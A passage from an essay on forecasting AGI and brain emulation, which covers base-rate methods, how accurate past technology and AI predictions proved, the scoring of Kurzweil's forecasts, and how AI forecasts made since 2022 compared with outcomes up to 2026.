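| 1956, when AI research began | 41% | 26% | 18% | 3% |
| 1650, when philosophers tried to express reasoning in symbols | 16% | 13% | 11% | 2% |
| 5000 BC, when people were already trying to save labour | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The choice of comparison class strongly affects the forecast unless the starting year is very early. The starting year matters most for people who think AGI looked easy at the outset, because they should be the most surprised by failure. Another fifty years without AGI should change the forecast little for someone who always expected it to take centuries.

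The last row is misleading because it counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research. Davidson reweighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, and found that the period from 5000 BC to 1956 was equivalent to only 139 to 220 modern years. With N at 300, this raises the chance by 2100 from 1% to 12–14%.

He also tried counting trials in units other than calendar years, such as each 1% increase in the total research done or in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so more trials fit into each year. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted research, and to 15% when he counted computing power, partly because he also gave weight to a later starting year. He combined the versions by intuition, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He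 considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers are to succeeding, though he acknowledged that many people would consider it the most important evidence. As a result, in the calendar-year version, six more years without AGI after 2020 lower the chance for the next year from 1/364 to 1/370, however much AI has improved in the meantime. The comparison classes can also go out of date. The rate at which mathematical conjectures are resolved, for example, comes from a period when people did all the mathematics, but AI has since begun to settle famous conjectures.

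The method works best as a starting point for someone who distrusts every detailed argument about AI. It shows that the failure to build AGI since 1956 is weak evidence against building it soon. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have assumed from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Scoring old predictions

Most past forecasts can't be scored, which makes it hard to learn from them which methods work. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence about forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead and concluded that the old ones teach very little. Some were precise enough to check, such as a 1980 prediction that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. Others were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast of "high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters that year also expected a central data store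 with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This could describe the early internet, but the date it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

Few of these forecasters stated how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but very overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Assessments of these predictions also usually lack a baseline, so easy predictions count as much as hard ones.

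Fye and colleagues (2013) graded a large collection of technology forecasts and tested which features were associated with accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. No other feature made a statistically significant difference. Experts were best at identifying what would eventually happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This fits the earlier evidence on cost trends, but the questions were not randomly assigned to methods. People extrapolate when they have data, and a technology with good data is probably easier to forecast by any method.

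Fye and colleagues also concluded that long-range forecasts succeed less often than random guesses. Muehlhauser didn't find their model of guessing convincing, and a good one is hard to imagine. Someone guessing among three possible answers will be right a third of the time, but there is no such success rate for a prediction that some invention will appear between 1972 and 1988.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by asking political experts to choose from fixed sets of answers to questions about events 1 to 25 years ahead. When he published the main results in 2005, hardly any forecasts longer than five years had come due. People often cite the 2005 results as proof that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years, but Muehlhauser says it fell only towards chance, and by less than he had expected. Tetlock and colleagues returned to the longer forecasts in 2023, when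 the 25-year questions could be scored. Specialists had beaten non-specialists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to borders. So expertise can still help after decades on some subjects. But these subjects change slowly, and "no change" is usually the right answer, whereas AGI or emulation would be a very large change.

Professional futurists have a poor record. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many had made predictions too vague to score. Of the rest, the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. An admirer had scored the same list of Kurzweil's predictions at 86%.

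Luu's examples show several ways a trend can mislead. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year. The true figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the growth wasn't accelerating. Alvin Toffler, in his 1970 book *Future Shock*, invited readers to extrapolate the speed of travel, from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit, just before the trend stopped. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a great many by 2005. The price did fall, but he misjudged how people would respond.

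The successful forecasters in Luu's comparison knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw much of how the internet would develop. This is evidence that detailed knowledge works better than relying on one big idea, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Luu admits he picked the successful forecasters from memory, and Yegge was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against other people's rash claims, a method that would never have predicted a revolution until it was nearly certain.

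Holden Karnofsky, writing on Cold Takes, judged an earlier generation that included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke more favorably. In his view they were fallible but not "blindly casting about". He accepts that no clear benchmark separates a good record from a bad one. The hit rate alone can't settle his disagreement with Luu. For example, if each of a hundred predictions had seemed to have a 2% chance of coming true, getting seven right would be impressive, but a reader who had believed all hundred would still have been badly misled.

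### Forecasting something that has never existed

The tested methods work for the inputs to a new technology. Computing has a long price record, so a forecaster can estimate both when a given amount will be affordable and how wrong that estimate may be. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated from 2007 to estimate that a computer able to run a detailed, level 5 emulation would cost $1 million in 2068. If price shocks are as large as Farmer and Lafond found for technologies improving at that speed, a forecast based on 20 years of data would typically miss the date by about 13 years, or 17 if good and bad years tend to cluster.

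That error is smaller than the uncertainty about how much detail an emulation needs. The date becomes 2042 if one level less detail is enough, and 2087 if one level more is necessary. Cost records can't show which level is right. They also can't show how likely the whole project is to fail, because every technology in the database had already worked.

The main attraction of base rates is that they apply to technologies that don't exist yet. For brain emulation, though, people disagree about whether the trials have begun. If they began with the 2008 roadmap, and the first-year chance of success was 1/300, Davidson's formula gives a 19% chance of success by 2100. If serious work hasn't started yet, as Sandberg's model allows, the chance is 20%. A first-year chance of 1/50 raises these figures to 52% and 60%. The forecast here depends much more on the comparison class used to set the first-year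 chance than on the starting year.

Forecasts of new technologies probably lose accuracy at least as much as forecasts of old ones as they look further ahead, because forecasters of something new have no past record to help them correct their errors. This is a reason to trust Schons's forecast of a fly emulation within three to eight years more than his date for a human one. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, but they need a quantity to measure. Nobody has yet found one for working out what a neuron does from its structure, which is the step that worries emulation researchers most.

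## How accurate have dated predictions about AI been?

Nobody has built human-level AI yet, so nobody can score most predictions of when it will arrive. Researchers can check how closely the predictions agree, which of them have already failed, and how well forecasters predicted smaller advances that have since happened. The failed dates for human-level AI were all too early, whereas most of the recent forecasts of what AI would be able to do were too late. Part of this contrast arises because, until human-level AI exists, a predicted date for it can fail only by being too early.

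### Ninety-five dates

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, taken from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Seven of the dates were after 2100. Armstrong and colleagues later reported that the other 88 had a standard deviation of 26 years. Human-level AI can first arrive on only one date, so most of the 95 predictions must be wrong by at least a decade.

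Forecasters disagree partly because they have different events in mind. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes how two AI researchers interpreted a question about machines roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took it to mean machines that process information on roughly the same principles as people, even if their abilities differ. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do about 80% of human jobs. In a brief survey, their answers would have seemed to be predictions of the same event.

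There is little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. Chance alone would have put about one in six in that range if the gap between the predicted date and the expected death had varied as widely as the predicted dates themselves.

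About a third of the predictions (34 of 95) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. A date that far away makes a researcher's work look important but will probably not be proven wrong before the researcher retires. AI Impacts considers the evidence for this pattern weak, and knows of little evidence that a bias causes it. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed the same pattern, which suggests that later predictors had learned little from earlier failures, though the sample is small. People who always predict AI in "about twenty years" will also be right eventually, and 16 to 25 years from 2012 is 2028 to 2037, when many forecasters now expect AGI.

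### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, and concluded that nobody seemed to have real expertise about when AI would arrive. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. Their database had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each predictor had reached a date, with eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". They had mistaken the 62 predictions marked "expert authority" for the experts' predictions and the other 33 for the non-experts'.

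The "expert authority" category seems to have covered experts who gave a date without explaining it and non-experts who relied on experts, so an expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Brooks, Good, Kurzweil, Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. These data therefore don't support the claim that experts do no better than anyone else.

Armstrong and Sotala unintentionally made a rough comparison between dates that rested on authority and dates reached in other ways, often with stated reasons. The two sets were similar. Of the dates that rested on authority, 34% fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, compared with 39% of the others. The standard deviations were 26 and 27 years, respectively.

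This comparison is too muddled to show whether forecasters use their mechanisms only to justify a date they had already chosen, as they might if giving reasons made no difference to the dates. The 33 predictions included extrapolated trends, philosophical arguments and restatements of earlier predictions as well as causal models. Many people in the other group had reasons they didn't mention on that occasion. Grace notes that Kurzweil gives much the same date whether or not he mentions hardware. Similar dates may also differ in reliability, since one person can reach 2040 by a sound calculation and another by a guess. Only the outcomes of many such forecasts would show which method works better.

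Grace preferred to compare people by field. Armstrong did this with an edited version of the data:

| Predictors | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but people who were trying to build AGI seem to have expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more about the problem, or people who thought AGI was a century away may have chosen to work on something else.

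### Whose dates get published

AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that because optimists are more likely to enter the field, the median date predicted by people in the field is about two decades too early. Publication adds a further bias of less than a decade, because someone who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to write about it, and will find more readers, than someone who expects nothing for two hundred years. Surveys reduce the publication bias by asking people who would not have volunteered a date.

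These estimates are rough guesses, and recent progress makes them look too large. They would move an AGI researcher's published date of 2040 to between 2060 and 2070, but adding twenty years to the forecasts of the past few years would have made most of them less accurate.

Selection also affects which predictions people can check. By 2012, a prediction of human-level AI could have failed only if its date was before 2012, so a sceptic's prediction of 2300 could not yet have failed. The 15 failed predictions were therefore certain to be too early, and they don't show that predictors in general were too optimistic.

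Some early predictions that failed are still informative because well-qualified people made specific claims. In 1955 John McCarthy, Claude Shannon and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They thought that ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judge that a reader at the time had good reason to trust the proposal, because it was careful and the four proposers knew more about computers than almost anyone. Yet all the tasks proved far harder than the four expected. Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, was more accurate in 1965 when he predicted that the optimism of the day would fade.

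Even a crude comparison between computers and the brain might have made the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop more cautious. One of them, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits (about nine kilobytes) of memory. Anyone who expected human abilities from such a machine was assuming that the brain wastes nearly all its processing. Moravec later took the size of the brain into account, and his predicted dates for hardware were much closer to what happened.

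### Scoring Kurzweil

Scoring every prediction in one book avoids relying on the striking ones that people remember. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong organised volunteers to score both lists on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle.

The first exercise, *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's text about 2009 into 172 predictions. Nine volunteers scored them, and a second group scored them through a volunteering website. In 2020, 34 people scored 105 predictions for 2019. Kurzweil had already graded his own predictions in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010).

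| Scorers | Predictions for | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a few years, which he thought acceptable because the book gave dates by decade. He also read his predictions generously, counting phones in pockets and music players clipped to blouses as fulfilling his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery.

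The volunteers' scores also have weaknesses. Some volunteers may not have known which products existed, and the scores depend on how Armstrong divided the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Volunteers scored this as two predictions, and one recalled marking the first false and the second true. A forecaster can gain points this way for saying that something will stay the same. For the 2019 list, the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would have counted as true.

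The scores measure Kurzweil's accuracy only roughly, and his own score is the least trustworthy. Counting late predictions as "essentially correct" also conflicts with his stated purpose. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he began studying trends because new technology businesses often fail by getting their timing wrong. A predicted date that is five years too early could lead a business to make that mistake.

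The volunteers' scores fell from 42% to about 24% when the predictions reached twenty years ahead instead of ten. The volunteers and the questions were different, but a fall was expected. Accuracy also varied by type of prediction. All the volunteers who scored the 2019 predictions judged the same five completely false, and most of these were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images in front of the caller's eyes. A commenter on the earlier exercise thought that Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology. Speech recognition and translation had become good just in time for 2019, while carbon nanotube chips were far from ready. If that is right, his record supports his dates for AI more than his dates for scanning brains. His best-known prediction, human-level AI by 2029, comes due in three years, and a poor average score doesn't mean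 that it will fail.

### Forecasts since 2022

Recent forecasters have answered questions with fixed dates and measurable outcomes, so they could either overestimate or underestimate progress. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters and subject experts predicted how AI models would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than the experts.

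Epoch AI scored 421 people who had forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through an AI newsletter or social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were fairly good:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
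| Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

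The mathematics forecast was partly luck or good timing, because a new OpenAI model raised the top score to 24% soon after the survey opened. The largest error was in forecasting the companies' combined revenue rate. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times. An outdated starting figure caused part of the error, since the actual rate was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Respondents also expected the public to become more worried than it did, so they did not consistently underestimate AI's effects.

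In Todd's comparison from October 2026, the general public did about as badly as the superforecasters, who had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. Todd also checked his own forecast from August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The faster progress seen since 2024 had continued. Todd had been unsure whether it would, so he had often chosen a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty.

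Revenue again exceeded the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasts for the wider economy were more accurate, since most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd sees none.

Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks they were only slightly so. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen. This is a useful rule of thumb for short-range predictions, though eighteen months is three times as long as they predicted.

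*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counted one success among five settled predictions as of September 2026. The successful prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than most, and five cases are too few to give a reliable success rate.

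*AI 2027* did unusually well. Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. If that pace continued, the superintelligence it describes for the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. The 70–90% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, so it calls for some of the same caution as Kurzweil's self-assessment. The scenario was also at the aggressive end of published forecasts, and when progress is fast, the most aggressive forecasts look best whether or not the reasoning behind them was sound. The events that have come true so far precede the scenario's most important step, in which AI takes over AI research.

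The scenario was too slow in one respect, the growth of AI company earnings. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

### Mathematics arrived decades early

The biggest recent error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. The median in the 2023 survey was about 2050, so the expected date moved slightly later even as AI improved.

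In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow. The researchers had expected it to take about 29 years, and it took 21 months. Williams reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November. On the same day, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

The researchers' median of 2054 still allowed some chance of success by 2026. If the chance had been the same every year, a 50% chance over 29 years would imply about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. One event with a 4% or 7% chance can happen even if the forecasts were sound. But forecasters also underestimated AI on several easier tests of mathematics, so they had probably misjudged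 the rate of progress.

Todd explains that he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Many critics of AI made the same assumption, which has turned out to be wrong in mathematics. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work produced about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check.

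In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an unpredictable insight, and took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close. In a simple version of that reasoning, a problem that has been open for n years has a k/(n + k) chance of being solved in the next k years. The hypothesis was 153 years old in 2012, so the formula gives a 14/167 chance, or about 8%, of a proof within 14 years. Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could date the proof by studying the problem itself. The progress of AI on other mathematics was a better clue, though still a poor one.

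### From one year to a hundred

Accuracy over a year or two helps to judge a long-range date only if people with different long-range dates also make different short-range predictions. The usual rule for updating a belief makes this precise:

new odds of early AGI = old odds × (chance of the result if AGI is early ÷ chance of the result if AGI is late)

If both sides expected the same result, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds between their views. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted somewhat higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree more about what high scores mean than about how fast scores will rise, so a year of accurate forecasts of test scores does little to settle which of them is right about AGI.

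A surprising result can change a forecast more. In an invented example, someone gives early AGI a 20% chance, and thinks that AI had a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2026 if AGI is early, but 1% if it is late. A solution multiplies the odds of early AGI by five, from 1:4 to 5:4, which raises its probability to 56%. Someone who thought that mathematics had little to do with general intelligence would consider a solution almost equally likely in both cases and would hardly change their forecast.

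As with cost trends, an error in the assumed rate of progress shifts distant dates most. If a forecaster in 2026 expects AGI in 2050 and then learns that progress is twice as fast as assumed, the remaining 24 years shrink to 12 and the date becomes 2038. But the correction is valid only if the progress measured is the kind that AGI requires. Test scores have risen much faster than expected, while effects on employment have been about as small as expected, so the size of the correction depends on which is the better guide to progress toward AGI.

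The recent errors don't justify moving the date of brain emulation earlier by the same factor. Predictions about brains have mostly erred in the other direction, expecting faster progress than occurred. For example, Markram predicted a simulated human brain by 2019, and Kurzweil expected brain data to double every year.

AI may soon give forecasters better help with such questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, though equalling them would not refute it. Alexander says researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on less ordinary questions, including conditional ones. Human brain emulation is a distant prospect, and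 forecasts of its date are conditional because the date depends heavily on whether superintelligence comes first. If superintelligence does not come first, forecasts of what would have happened after it can never be checked.
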